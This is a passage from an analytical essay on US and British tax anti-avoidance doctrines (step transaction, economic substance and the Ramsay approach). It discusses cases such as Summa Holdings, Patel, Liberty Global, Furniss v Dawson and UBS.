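Nobody disputed that the steps belonged to one plan, and the court found that tax was the main reason for choosing them. But it could not find a step to drop. Esmark could have exchanged Vickers for its shareholders' shares and let them sell it to Mobil, or sold Vickers and spent the cash on its own shares, or taken the route it chose. Each route took two steps and left everyone in the same position, so none was more direct. The government's version "does not simply combine steps; it invents new ones". Esmark never received Mobil's cash, and it could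 not have forced its shareholders to sell.

Mobil owned its Esmark shares for less than a day, about as briefly as Elder's company held Weston's other stores. But those stores went back where they came from, while the people who sold to Mobil gave up their Esmark shares for good. How long someone holds property therefore matters less than whether the next step reverses the transfer. The court also admitted that Esmark's route and the government's did not differ economically, but Esmark won partly because Congress had made the tax depend on the form.

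### How far the IRS joins the same kind of series

Some provisions limit how far the IRS can join steps. A company that buys another company's shares often prefers to be taxed as if it had bought the assets, because it can then base its depreciation on the price it paid. Courts used to allow this if the buyer promptly liquidated the company it had bought. In 1982 Congress replaced that approach with section 338 of the tax code, which lets the buyer use the new price only if it makes a formal election.

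In the IRS's *Revenue Ruling 2001-46* (2001), a buyer's new subsidiary merges into the target, whose shareholders receive 70% of their payment in the buyer's voting shares and 30% in cash. The target then merges into the buyer. On its own, the first merger involves too much cash to be a reorganisation, so it would count as a taxable purchase of shares. The IRS joined the steps into a single merger, which does qualify. Joining them did not conflict with section 338, because the buyer in a reorganisation keeps the target's existing tax basis in its assets instead of getting a new one based on the price paid.

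The IRS's *Revenue Ruling 2008-25* (2008) begins in almost the same way. The target has assets of 150 and debts of 50, and its only shareholder, A, receives 90 in the buyer's shares and 10 in cash. But the target then liquidates into the buyer instead of merging with it. The IRS reached its answer in three stages:

- It joined the steps to test whether the first merger was a reorganisation. On its own, that merger would have qualified, but it failed once the liquidation counted, because the target no longer held its assets.
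- It then tested the series as a direct acquisition of the assets. This failed too, because the buyer had paid 10 in cash and taken over 50 of debt. That made 60 of the 150, or 40%, that it had not paid in shares, and the limit is 20%.
- Joining the steps completely would therefore have produced a taxable purchase of the assets, with a new cost and no election. The IRS separated the steps again, and taxed a purchase of shares followed by a tax-free liquidation.

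The Tax Adviser's *Characterizing multistep transactions* (2020) points out that the parties to both rulings were in the same economic and legal position before and after their transactions. Yet A, who took 90% in shares, gets no exemption, while shareholders who took only 70% get one. This makes more sense as a way of protecting section 338 than as a difference in substance, since the IRS stopped joining steps at the point where the buyer would have gained something that Congress had reserved for an election.

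Buyers and sellers can also choose to keep some steps separate, or, as The Tax Adviser puts it, to "turn off the step-transaction doctrine". Under regulations described in the IRS's *Effect of Elections in Certain Multi-Step Transactions* (2006), a purchase of shares remains a purchase if the parties make a valid joint election, even if a later merger would otherwise turn the series into a reorganisation.

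### Summa Holdings: vehicles designed to be empty

In the Sixth Circuit's *Summa Holdings v. Commissioner* (2017), a family combined two tax-saving vehicles that Congress had created for separate purposes. One was the domestic international sales corporation (DISC), which lowers tax on exports. An exporter deducts the "commissions" it pays its DISC, and the DISC owes no tax on them and doesn't have to do anything to earn them. The other was the Roth individual retirement account. Savers put in income that has already been taxed, and they owe no tax on the growth or later withdrawals. In 2008 no one could contribute more than $5,000, and single people earning over $116,000 could contribute nothing.

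The Benenson family controlled Summa Holdings, a group of manufacturers. In 2001, two sons each put $3,500 into a Roth account, and each account paid $1,500 for half the shares of a new DISC called JC Export. The accounts then sold those shares to JC Holding, which the two accounts owned equally. From 2002, Summa paid commissions to JC Export, which passed them to JC Holding as dividends. JC Holding paid tax of about 33% and sent the rest to the accounts. By the end of 2008, the accounts had received $5,182,314 this way. Despite the substantial tax, the arrangement was attractive mainly because millions of dollars could then grow tax-free in the accounts. The sons each earned over $500,000 in 2008, too much to be allowed to contribute to a Roth account themselves.

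The Commissioner accepted that every step complied with the tax code, but for 2008 he recharacterised the commissions as dividends from Summa to its main shareholders, followed by contributions of $1,119,503 to each son's account. This denied Summa its deduction and made the contributions subject to a 6% penalty tax. The Tax Court agreed with the recharacterisation, but the Sixth Circuit reversed.

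Judge Sutton accepted that courts should look past a taxpayer's labels when applying words such as "income" or "reorganization". Gregory had claimed a reorganisation when nothing was reorganised. But Congress had designed DISCs to be "all form and no substance", so it made no sense to object that JC Export did nothing. The tax code also expressly provided for retirement accounts to own DISC shares. In 1989 Congress had responded to earlier planning by taxing the dividends these accounts received from DISCs, and the family had paid that tax.

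The Commissioner's version was also no more direct. Sutton counted two steps in each version, a payment out of Summa and a transfer into the accounts. He thought that if the result was a loophole, Congress should close it.

Sutton also objected that the Commissioner's power to recharacterise such transactions was a "one-way street", because he knew of no case in which the Commissioner had used it to reduce a taxpayer's bill. Revenue Ruling 2001-46 is at least a partial counterexample, because it joined the steps and so turned a taxable sale into a reorganisation.

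The weak point in the family's plan may have been the price of the shares. Each account paid a dollar a share for half of a company that would soon receive millions from the family business. If the shares were worth much more than a dollar in 2001, the difference might have counted as an excess contribution, and the Commissioner could have argued this without rewriting any steps. He never challenged the price, perhaps because JC Export was new and had received nothing yet. A dissenting judge in *Liberty Global*, a later case on economic substance, relied on Sutton's opinion.

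### Taxpayers and the form they chose

Taxpayers have more trouble than the government getting a transaction's form disregarded, usually because they chose that form and could have chosen another. IRS advice on a 2012 request cites the Supreme Court's *National Alfalfa* (1974) and the Third Circuit's *Danielson* (1967) for this.

In *Danielson*, the sellers of a company signed an agreement that set a specific price for their promise not to compete with the buyer. Money for such a promise is ordinary income, so they later argued that the money was really part of the price of their shares, which would have made it a capital gain. The Tax Court accepted their evidence, but the Third Circuit reversed. It held that a party can escape the tax consequences of such an agreement only with evidence that would allow a court to change the contract or refuse to enforce it, such as proof of fraud or duress.

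Some appeals courts follow *Danielson*, while others let taxpayers disown the form of their transaction if they have "strong proof" that it did not match reality, a standard that is easier to meet but still demanding. The Tax Adviser's *Limitations on Taxpayers' Ability to Disavow Tax Consequences of Contract Terms* describes a 2008 case in which a former Ernst & Young partner had exchanged her interest in the firm for restricted shares. The court applied the strong-proof standard and still held her to the share value in the documents she had signed.

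The Tax Court has never accepted the *Danielson* rule, according to *Judge Halpern Synthesizes Taxpayer and IRS Burdens* (2021), a blog post about *Complex Media Inc. v. Commissioner* (2021). There, the court let a company disown the form of its own deal. King Enterprises and the McDonald's subsidiaries had also persuaded courts to join steps in their favour, but they were arguing about how their contracts fitted together, whereas the sellers in *Danielson* wanted to contradict a term they had signed. Holding sellers to such terms stops a buyer and a seller from each lowering their own tax by reporting the same payment inconsistently.

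### A working rule

These cases support a rough rule that a court should rewrite a series of steps only when the series replaces a real, simpler transaction and the difference between the two matters under the statute. In the 100-unit example, removing the short-lived new company leaves a direct payout of the asset, which the old company could easily have made and which the statute taxes more heavily. If the owner had instead liquidated the whole old company, the tax might also have been lower than on a dividend, but there would have been no extra step to remove.

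The rule helps least when two provisions lead to different answers, as in *Summa Holdings*. Congress had capped contributions to Roth accounts but had also let those accounts own companies that could receive unlimited dividends.

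## Testing whether the steps changed anything besides tax

Under the step transaction doctrine, a court decides which steps belong together. Under the separate economic substance doctrine, it can deny a tax benefit because the transaction changed nothing meaningful besides tax, or because the taxpayer had no substantial non-tax purpose for it. American courts developed the economic substance doctrine from *Gregory*, and Congress wrote it into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010.

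### The two requirements and how profit counts

Before 2010, the appeals courts disagreed about how to combine the two questions. According to the U.S. Tax Court's *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), some courts respected a transaction only if it had both real economic effects and a non-tax purpose, others accepted either one, and a third group weighed several factors.

Section 7701(o) requires both that the transaction change the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" and that the taxpayer have a "substantial purpose" for it, in each case apart from federal income tax effects. The owner in the 100-unit example fails both requirements if the new company lasts a week, because its only advantage over a direct dividend is the lower tax. If the new company runs a business for five years, the owner has a reasonable case for meeting both.

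A taxpayer might try to pass by adding a small profit. Under section 7701(o), expected pre-tax profit counts only if its present value (what the future amount is worth today) is substantial in relation to that of the expected tax benefits. Suppose the owner's new company rents out the asset for 3 before the liquidation, and the lawyers charge 2. Fees count as expenses, so the profit is 1, against a tax saving of 28. Even 1 overstates what the steps added, because the old company could have rented out the asset itself.

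Congress set no minimum ratio, so planners cannot calculate in advance how much profit is enough. Congress also did not require a profit, so a taxpayer may rely on some other meaningful change instead. A state tax saving that follows from the federal one does not count, and neither do higher reported earnings that come only from paying less federal tax.

### An eye surgeon's insurance companies

In *Patel*, the Tax Court considered for the first time when the codified doctrine applies. Dr. Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, formed two small companies, called microcaptives, to insure his own businesses. The businesses deducted the premiums they paid. A microcaptive could choose to pay tax only on its investment income if its yearly premiums were no more than $1.2 million (later $2.2 million). Patel could therefore move money from his businesses to a company he owned without either of them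 paying tax on it.

In the years at issue, 2013 to 2016, the businesses paid the microcaptives just over $4.5 million. They also kept buying ordinary insurance for $68,000 to $106,000 a year, and it covered many of the same risks. Patel's assistant asked in an email "what the max is that we can pay into the captive". The microcaptives paid about half of their premiums into a shared pool and got much of the money back within a year.

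The Tax Court had already ruled in 2024 that none of this was insurance, so the Patels lost the deductions. It still considered economic substance because the penalties depended on it. The money had moved in a circle, which left the Patels' economic position largely unchanged. As for purpose, nobody had studied whether the businesses needed a microcaptive, and Patel's advisers wrote a business plan only after he had decided to form one. The actuary who was supposed to price the risks changed the premiums on request.

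The penalty for a transaction without economic substance is 20% of the resulting underpayment. It rises to 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts on the return or in an attached statement. The Patels underpaid by about $484,000 in 2014, so non-disclosure raised their penalty from about $97,000 to $194,000. If the owner in the 100-unit example lost in court, the underpayment would be 28, and the penalty would add 5.6 with disclosure or 11.2 without it.

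Adequate disclosure means giving the tax authority enough detail to see that there may be a dispute. A taxpayer may leave out some of the facts, but the court, quoting an earlier decision, said that a hint that would "intrigue the likes of Sherlock Holmes" is not enough. The Patels' returns did not mention the pool, how the premiums were set or how the money came back to the family. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) reads *Patel* as also ruling out disclosure after the return is filed. Taxpayers can escape many other penalties by showing that they acted reasonably and in good faith, for instance by relying on competent advice, but Congress allowed no such defence to this one.

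In May 2026, the Tax Court applied the 40% rate to another microcaptive arrangement in *Kadau v. Commissioner*. The blog post *More on the Economic Substance Doctrine (ESD) and Relevancy in § 7701(o)* (Federal Tax Procedure, 2026) calls the result unsurprising on the facts.

### Perrigo: a transfer that carried real risk

In *Perrigo Company and Subsidiaries v. United States of America*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan ruled for the taxpayer on September 25, 2025. Perrigo, an American seller of generic medicines, had a contract with the Israeli manufacturer Dexcel to sell generic omeprazole, a heartburn drug, in the United States. It assigned the contract to an affiliate of its Israeli business, which lowered the American tax on later sales. The IRS moved all of the affiliate's omeprazole income back to Perrigo's American companies. Perrigo paid about $143 million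 in tax, penalties and interest and sued for a refund.

The government had plenty of evidence. The affiliate had no employees and received no capital until shortly before the drug went on sale. Perrigo had prepared the assignment papers late and given them an earlier effective date. An executive testified that the business ran just as it had before.

Judge Jonker nevertheless found that the affiliate had taken on a real risk. At the time of the assignment, regulators had not approved Dexcel's product, and patent litigation could have delayed it until it could no longer make much money. The affiliate borrowed to pay for the contract, bought the drug from Dexcel and paid Perrigo's American company to distribute it. Jonker compared Perrigo to someone holding a lottery ticket before the draw. If Perrigo had moved the contract after the drug's success was certain, the affiliate would have received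 income without risking a loss.

The assignment came before section 7701(o), so Jonker applied the older case law, and he did not think its purpose test was demanding. A taxpayer may find it harder to prove a "substantial" purpose under the statute. Perrigo also lost part of its saving because its affiliate had paid too little for the contract, and the court set a higher price under separate rules for deals between related companies. Perrigo had asked for about $111 million. The final judgment of January 27, 2026 awarded it $89.2 million, according to EY's *District court judge approves final judgment in case on economic substance doctrine* (2026). Law360's *Perrigo Company v. United States of America* reports that the government has appealed to the Sixth Circuit.

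### Choosing "the transaction"

Both requirements apply to "the transaction", a term Congress defined only to say that it includes a series of transactions. A broad plan almost always has some business purpose, even though a single step inside it may have none. The side that persuades the court to accept its definition of the transaction has therefore often won the case.

The Federal Circuit's *Coltec Industries v. United States* (2006) is the best-known example. Coltec's subsidiary Garlock faced many asbestos claims. In 1996 Garlock transferred a $375 million promissory note to a sister company, Garrison, which took over responsibility for the claims and gave Garlock shares in return. The claims made these shares nearly worthless. But Garlock had not yet deducted the expected cost of the claims, so under the rules of the time it did not have to subtract that cost from its tax basis in the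 shares. It sold the shares to two banks for $500,000 and reported a loss of more than $378 million.

The trial judge ruled for Coltec and wrote that using the economic substance doctrine to override compliance with the tax code "would violate the separation of powers". Concern about that ruling was one of Congress's reasons for enacting section 7701(o).

On appeal, Coltec argued that it had a good business reason to put its asbestos claims under one company's management. The Federal Circuit accepted Coltec's reading of the technical rules, but it tested only the step that produced the tax benefit, the exchange of the note for Garrison's promise to take over the claims. The exchange left Garlock liable to the people it had harmed and only moved the note between companies in the same group. Coltec could have had Garrison manage the claims without it. The court therefore disregarded the exchange,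 and Coltec lost the deduction.

This approach stops a planner from hiding an empty step inside a useful project. But a court can make almost any step look pointless by isolating it. For example, if a company moves cash between subsidiaries before buying a factory, the transfer viewed alone only moves the company's own money around.

Choosing the boundary can resemble joining steps, and courts have sometimes confused the economic substance doctrine with the step transaction doctrine. In *GSS Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (2023), the Federal Circuit set aside a trial court's judgment for mixing them. A series of steps can fail one test and pass the other. The sale of Tenco to Minute Maid had obvious economic substance, since cash, notes and shares changed hands between unrelated companies, yet the court joined it to the merger that followed. In *Knetsch v. United States* (1960),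 the Supreme Court denied interest deductions because the borrower's loans offered nothing of substance apart from the deduction, and it did not need to join the loans to anything. The remedies also differ, because a court applying the step transaction doctrine has to find another transaction to tax, whereas a court applying the economic substance doctrine can just refuse the benefit.

### Project Soy

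The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (April 21, 2026) concerned a plan code-named Project Soy. Liberty Global, the American part of a telecommunications group, planned to sell its 56.6% stake in Telenet Group Holding, a Belgian company, to its British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion.

When an American company sells a foreign subsidiary, its gain counts as a dividend up to its share of the subsidiary's accumulated earnings. Under the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017, the company can often deduct that dividend in full, so more earnings in Telenet Holding would mean less tax on the sale. Liberty Global would normally have owed tax on those earnings as they arose, but that tax applied only if the subsidiary had an American shareholder on the last day of its tax year. If Liberty Global sold before December 31, it could create untaxed earnings and use them to shelter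 the gain.

The group carried out the plan over four days in December 2018:

1. Telenet Group, the operating company, reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion. This gave its owner, Telenet Holding, a claim against it for billions of dollars.
2. Telenet Holding bought a financing company from Telenet Group for $4. The financing company had lent money to Telenet Group, but American tax law still treated all three as one company, so the loans did not yet count.
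3. Telenet Group replaced some of its ordinary shares with debt and debt-like preferred shares. It then became a type of Belgian company that American law always taxes separately from its owner. The internal debts now counted for tax, and the law treated Telenet Holding as having exchanged its business for shares and debt at a huge gain.
4. Liberty Global's subsidiary sold the stake in Telenet Holding to the British parent for a $3.2 billion note.

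By the district court's figures, the first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings. A 56.6% share of that is about $2.7 billion, enough to cover the $2.4 billion gain.

In June 2019 the Treasury issued a regulation, retroactive to the start of 2018, that closed the gap. Liberty Global followed it on its original return and paid the tax. Two months later it filed an amended return claiming the full $2.4 billion deduction, then sued for a refund of about $110 million. The district court struck down the regulation because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation, so the government had to rely on the economic substance doctrine.

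Liberty Global admitted that each of the first three steps "served no substantial non-tax purpose" and did not meaningfully change its economic position. It relied on the argument that the doctrine was not relevant to Project Soy, and it lost in the Tenth Circuit by two votes to one. The case was a refund suit, and the court imposed no penalty.

Judge Murphy, joined by Judge Moritz, reasoned that courts had disregarded empty transactions for decades, even when they met the literal terms of the tax code. Congress had defined the codified doctrine as that same common law doctrine, so the doctrine could still apply to a transaction that technically complied with the code. The majority thought it applies when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress". The district court had found that Congress meant the deduction only for earnings exempt from the tax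 that Liberty Global avoided, and the company did not contest this on appeal.

Liberty Global also argued that Project Soy consisted of basic business choices, such as forming a corporation and deciding between debt and shares. A congressional committee had said the 2010 law would generally not affect such choices. Murphy answered that the relevant transaction was the whole project. Liberty Global had conceded that it probably would not have taken the first three steps if it had not been planning the sale. He warned that if one ordinary step could protect a series, advisers would quickly learn to put one in every plan.

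The court in *Coltec* examined one step when the taxpayer wanted it to consider the whole project, while the court in *Liberty Global* considered the whole project when the taxpayer wanted each step judged separately. Both choices make sense as answers to the planner's argument, but they give little guidance on where the next court will draw the boundary. The *Liberty Global* majority also changed the boundary within its own decision, using the whole project to decide that the doctrine was relevant and then upholding a ruling that disregarded three steps and taxed the fourth. Liberty Global argued that the doctrine must apply to all of the steps or none, but too late for the court to consider it. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) draws the practical lesson that companies must define the scope of a transaction carefully.

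### Judge Eid's dissent

Judge Eid thought the doctrine was relevant only where the provision that grants the tax benefit depends on economic reality or on the taxpayer's motive. Gregory's exemption required a "reorganization", Knetsch's deduction required real "indebtedness", and many other cases depended on whether the taxpayer had suffered a "loss". She argued that in each case the court was asking whether the taxpayer had really done what a word in the statute described.

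Eid contrasted these with provisions that let taxpayers choose a form for tax reasons alone, such as the rules on how to classify a company. Her closest comparison was *Cottage Savings* (1991), in which the Supreme Court allowed a deduction for losses on a deal that was meant to generate them and did not substantially affect the taxpayer's economic position. The losses were real, and the taxpayer could choose when to claim them. Eid thought Liberty Global had likewise made a real gain and chosen when to sell. She also read *Summa Holdings* as protecting steps that each complied with the code, whatever Congress would have thought of the combination. The majority limited that case to vehicles that Congress had designed to lack substance.

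Eid's best argument is about the word "artificial". The government accepted that it would have taxed the earnings from the third step if the sale had come after year-end, so she asked how earnings could be artificial on December 28 and real on December 31. Her question undermines the label, but it is a weaker answer to the majority's point about purpose, because Liberty Global would have had no reason to create billions in earnings if it expected to pay tax on them.

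### When the doctrine is "relevant"

Section 7701(o) covers "any transaction to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant", and courts must decide relevance as if the section "had never been enacted". Eid pointed out that this is difficult because no court had used the word "relevant" in this way before 2010. Judges have to rely on older cases that didn't address the question, and they have reached different answers.

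| | When the doctrine is relevant | Project Soy | Patel's microcaptives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **District court in *Liberty Global*** | When the transaction fails the two requirements | Relevant | Relevant |
| **Tenth Circuit majority** | When the taxpayer uses the code mechanically for a benefit Congress did not intend | Relevant | Probably relevant |
| **Tax Court in *Patel*** | When courts have applied the doctrine in similar circumstances | Uncertain | Relevant |
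| **Judge Eid** | When the provision granting the benefit depends on economic reality or motive | Not relevant | Probably relevant |

In *Patel*, 18 Tax Court judges agreed, without dissent, that relevance is a separate question from the two requirements. They reasoned that the word "relevant" would otherwise have no effect, and they openly disagreed with the district court in *Liberty Global*. To decide whether the doctrine was relevant, they looked for earlier cases about insurance. The closest was *Malone & Hyde*, a 1995 decision in which the Sixth Circuit denied deductions for premiums that ended up with the taxpayer's own thinly funded insurer in Bermuda. Having such a close precedent made *Patel* easy to decide, but the decision gives little guidance to an adviser with a new kind of transaction. Miller & Chevalier thinks it gives "only limited insight" into when the doctrine is relevant.

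The Tenth Circuit majority never said whether relevance is a separate question. Murphy called the issue "a red herring" because the district court had also found that Project Soy defeated Congress's purpose, which made the doctrine relevant on any view he thought the precedents supported. So the conflict with *Patel* is narrower than it first appears. Still, Davis Polk (2026) sees tension between the rulings, and Alston & Bird (2026) complains that the Tenth Circuit gave no "crisp test".

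On August 17, 2026, the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case before all its active judges. Three of the twelve, Hartz, Tymkovich and Eid, voted to rehear it. Writing for the three, Eid cited *Patel*, which supports her view that a separate inquiry is needed but does not clearly support her view of what that inquiry should be. In April she had relied on a 2001 decision in favour of the delivery company UPS to argue that the doctrine has no role in a choice between debt and shares. The Tax Court cites the same decision as one where the doctrine was relevant and the taxpayer satisfied it.

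Liberty Global could still petition the Supreme Court. The usual 90-day period ended in mid-November 2026, but the Court can grant extra time. I found no public reports up to early December that the company had filed a petition.

Eid's main objection was that the majority's approach gave the government "a blank check" to use the doctrine against any transaction it disliked. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* describes how business groups repeated the phrase when they supported a rehearing. The majority's answer is that the statute's purpose limits the doctrine, which gives way if Congress wants to reward an economically empty transaction. The government's power is also limited because it must persuade a judge that Congress didn't intend the benefit. But a planner has to predict what that judge will decide Congress meant, often about two provisions that nobody in Congress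 considered together. Liberty Global made the majority's task easier by not arguing that Congress intended its deduction.

Eid's test would be easier to apply in advance, and therefore easier to plan around. An adviser could build a plan entirely from provisions that do not mention economic reality or motive, and it would be safe from this doctrine however little it accomplished, though other doctrines could still apply. Eid herself would have sent *Liberty Global* back for the district court to consider the step transaction doctrine. The company had conceded that it probably would not have taken the first three steps without the sale, which would have been strong evidence under that doctrine that the steps were interdependent.

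## How British courts read tax statutes against a whole series of steps

British courts judge tax schemes by interpreting the statute, without a step transaction doctrine or an economic substance doctrine. A judge works out what kind of transaction Parliament meant a provision to cover, and then whether the facts, "viewed realistically", fit that description. Lawyers call this the Ramsay approach, after a 1981 case. It resembles Judge Eid's position in *Liberty Global* because the wording of each provision determines whether an empty step matters.

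### From Ramsay to Craven v White

For decades after the Duke of Westminster's case, British courts read tax statutes literally and taxed each legally valid step by itself. W.T. Ramsay, a farming company, made a taxable gain of £187,977 when it sold its farm, according to the report of *W.T. Ramsay Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (House of Lords, 1981). It relied on the courts' approach when it bought a ready-made scheme to produce a loss that would cancel the gain.

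Ramsay acquired a company and made it two equal loans. It then moved all the interest from one loan to the other. The loan that now paid double interest rose in value, and Ramsay sold it at a gain that it said was exempt from tax. The company, which owed the interest, lost about as much value, so Ramsay sold its shares at a loss and tried to deduct that loss. Apart from the fees, Ramsay was no richer or poorer.

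The Lords refused the deduction. Lord Wilberforce took "loss" to mean a real loss, because capital gains tax "is not a tax on arithmetical differences". To see whether Ramsay had really lost anything, he had to consider the gain and the loss together. In the UK Supreme Court's *UBS AG v Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2016), Lord Reed credited *Ramsay* with leading judges to read tax statutes for their purpose, as they already read other statutes, and to decide from that purpose whether to examine one step or the whole series.

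Wilberforce did not require a contract to complete the series. It is enough, as the Upper Tribunal summarised the rule in *Andrew Berry v HM Revenue and Customs* (2011), that the parties expect to carry out all the steps and that there is "no likelihood in practice" that they will not. This rule is much wider than the American binding commitment test.

The steps in *Ramsay* cancelled each other out, but those in *Furniss v Dawson* (1984) had lasting effects. The Dawson family wanted to sell its shares in a clothing business to an outside buyer. It first exchanged them for shares in Greenjacket, a new Isle of Man company, and Greenjacket sold the clothing shares to the buyer the same day. The exchange was not taxable, so the family expected to owe nothing until it sold its Greenjacket shares.

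The Lords taxed the Dawsons as if they had sold directly to the buyer. Lord Brightman reasoned that if the parties had planned the whole series in advance and a step had no commercial purpose apart from saving tax, the court should disregard that step and tax "the end result". But Greenjacket had received and kept the money, so the Dawsons owed tax on a price they were never paid. The Lords went further in rewriting the transaction than the American courts were willing to go in *Grove* or *Esmark*.

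*Craven v White* (1988) limited this approach. The owners in that case also exchanged their shares for shares in an Isle of Man company, but they were still negotiating with two possible partners and did not know whether either deal would go through. By three votes to two, the Lords treated the exchange and the eventual sale as separate transactions, despite the owners' wish to save tax, because the sale was not practically certain at the time of the exchange.

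This makes sense for owners who really do not know whether they will find a buyer. It also gave planners a reason to add some uncertainty to a plan they fully expected to complete.

### A chance of failure, added on purpose

Scottish Provident Institution (SPI), a mutual life insurer, tried this with options on gilts (British government bonds). The tax rules were about to change. Under the old rules, SPI owed no tax on the premium it received for granting an option. Under the new rules, it could deduct a loss when the other side used the option.

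Before the change, SPI gave Citibank the right to buy gilts from it at 70, far below their expected market price, in return for a large premium. Citibank gave SPI the right to buy the same quantity back at 90. After the change, each would use its option, and SPI would claim a loss on its sale at 70.

Suppose the gilts trade at 100, so that SPI receives a premium of 30 for the option it sells to Citibank and pays 10 for the one it buys. SPI is 20 ahead until both sides exercise their options.

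| | Gilts stay at 100 | Gilts fall to 85 |
|---|---|---|
| **Premiums, net** | SPI gains 20 | SPI gains 20 |
| **Citibank buys at 70** | SPI loses 30 | SPI loses 15 |
| **SPI may buy at 90** | SPI gains 10 | SPI does not use its option |
| **Result for SPI before tax** | 0 | 5 |

If the gilts stay at 90 or above, the payments between SPI and Citibank cancel out. SPI has no real loss, but it claims a tax loss of 20 because the premiums fall under the old rules and the options are used under the new ones. If the gilts fall below 90, SPI has no reason to use its option, and Citibank loses money. SPI argued that this possibility made the two options separate. The tribunal that first heard the case agreed because it found the possibility genuine.

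The House of Lords reversed that decision in November 2004. Lord Nicholls accepted that the risk was real but saw "no commercial reason" for choosing a price of 90. Prices of 60 and 80 would have left the same gap of 20 and saved the same tax, and the scheme could then have failed only if gilts fell below 80. The planners had chosen 90 to create "an outside chance" of failure, small enough for both sides to accept. The court therefore judged the scheme as the parties intended it to work, and held that Citibank had no real entitlement to gilts that SPI would immediately take back. Nicholls warned that otherwise every scheme would soon include "anti-Ramsay devices".

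In late 2003 a firm called Abacus was selling a gilt scheme whose brochure said that the chance of the price falling too far "must be at least 7%". According to vLex's report of the first tribunal decision, the firm appeared to have relied on SPI's earlier win in Scotland's Court of Session. One client, Andrew Berry, bought gilts for about £6.5 million and sold them about half an hour later for £6.1 million under an option. He had already received roughly the difference as payment for the option. If the price had fallen too far, he could have cancelled his purchase and paid back about what he had received for the option. The Upper Tribunal dismissed his claim for a loss of £400,000, noting that the quantity of gilts each client bought depended on how large a loss the client wanted.

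The doubt in *Craven* came from outsiders, who could still refuse to buy, whereas Abacus and SPI's advisers had deliberately created theirs. *Astall v Revenue & Customs* (2009), another case about a marketed scheme, went further. According to Maitland Chambers' summary, a court may ignore even a real commercial possibility if the parties proceeded as though it did not matter. That brings back some of the difficulty of the American end result test, because a judge has to infer what the parties expected.

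Suppose the owner in the 100-unit example promises to liquidate the new company unless a share index jumps within three weeks, which has a 10% chance of happening. An American court using the binding commitment test would have to decide whether a conditional promise counts. A British court could ignore the condition, but it would still have to decide whether Parliament meant the lower tax on liquidations to cover a company that existed only to be liquidated.

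### A pipeline under the Irish Sea

On the day SPI lost, the same five House of Lords judges decided *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson (Inspector of Taxes)* (2004) for the taxpayer. An Irish state gas company had built a pipeline from Scotland to Ireland. On December 31, 1993, it sold most of the pipeline to Barclays Mercantile, a leasing company in the Barclays group, for about £91 million and leased it back for more than 30 years. Barclays Mercantile claimed capital allowances, the British deductions for depreciation.

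The tax authority objected that the Irish company could not freely spend the £91 million. The money went into deposits that secured the future rent, and it returned to Barclays. The arrangement seemed to have little substance compared with an ordinary loan to build a pipeline.

But the statute gave the allowance to a trader who had spent capital on plant "wholly and exclusively for the purposes of the trade" and owned the plant as a result. Barclays Mercantile's trade was buying equipment and leasing it out, and it had bought the pipeline for that purpose. The Lords held that these conditions concerned only the buyer's spending and purposes, so what the seller did with the price was irrelevant. This is a sound reading of an allowance for depreciation, since Barclays Mercantile did own an asset that was wearing out.

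The judges in *Barclays Mercantile* also corrected some lawyers' view that *Ramsay* had created "a new jurisprudence governed by special rules of its own". Brightman's formula in *Furniss* had encouraged this view, since a court could apply the formula without discussing a statute. After *Barclays Mercantile*, the lack of a commercial purpose still often counts against a step, but only if the provision depends on commercial reality.

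### Why Mayes won and UBS lost

David Mayes used a scheme called SHIPS 2, which relied on second-hand life insurance policies. A Jersey resident paid £10,000 for two policies and sold them to a Luxembourg company. According to International Adviser, that company borrowed money to pay in much larger premiums and withdrew them within a month. Mayes then acquired the policies and cashed them in.

The tax rules let a policyholder withdraw 5% of the premiums each year and treated anything above that as a gain, even if the holder was only taking back his own money. Suppose the Luxembourg company paid in 100 and withdrew 100. Nobody was better off, but the formula produced a gain of 95. The company was foreign, so it owed no British tax on that gain. When a policy ended, a second formula corrected for earlier gains that had turned out to be too high. It gave the final holder a deduction of up to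 95 against income taxed at the higher rate. Mayes claimed this deduction although nobody had paid tax on the gain.

The payment in and the withdrawal cancelled each other out, as the steps in *Ramsay* had, and nobody disputed that the purpose was to avoid tax. Yet Mayes won in the High Court in 2009 and in the Court of Appeal in 2011. Mrs Justice Proudman tested the provisions on hypothetical policyholders and found that they could produce unfair or arbitrary results. She concluded that Parliament had used a formula rather than trying to measure real gains. New Law Journal's *Mayes v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2011) reports that the Court of Appeal agreed that the Ramsay approach applied to these provisions. But a purposive reading cannot always fill a gap in a statute. Accountancy Age's *HMRC refused leave to appeal insurance avoidance scheme* (2011) reports that the Supreme Court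 refused to hear a further appeal in November 2011.

Her reasoning is persuasive on this point. If a formula taxes ordinary policyholders on gains they never made, the tax authority can hardly insist on commercial reality only when the formula helps the taxpayer. Today Mayes would also face a statutory rule against abusive arrangements, which Parliament enacted in 2013.

UBS used its scheme in the same tax year, 2003–04. It wanted to pay bonuses to 426 employees in Britain without income tax. Instead of cash, it gave them shares in ESIP, a new Jersey company into which it had paid £91.88 million. Employees normally owe tax when they receive shares, but Parliament had made an exception for "restricted securities", which included shares that the employee might have to give up for less than their market value.

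To meet this definition, UBS added a condition. If the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, closed more than 6.5% above its starting level at any time in a three-week period, the employees would have to sell their shares for 90% of their value. UBS set the trigger so that this had a 6% to 12% chance of happening. ESIP bought options that would cover nearly all of the loss if the index rose that far. The planners first intended to cover all of it, but decided a "deliberate near miss" was safer.

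An employee therefore had about a 10% chance of losing 0.8% of the bonus. On a £1,000 share, the expected loss was 80 pence, compared with £410 in income tax and national insurance. The index never reached the trigger. Deutsche Bank used a similar scheme, in which employees forfeited their shares if they resigned or were dismissed for misconduct within about eight weeks.

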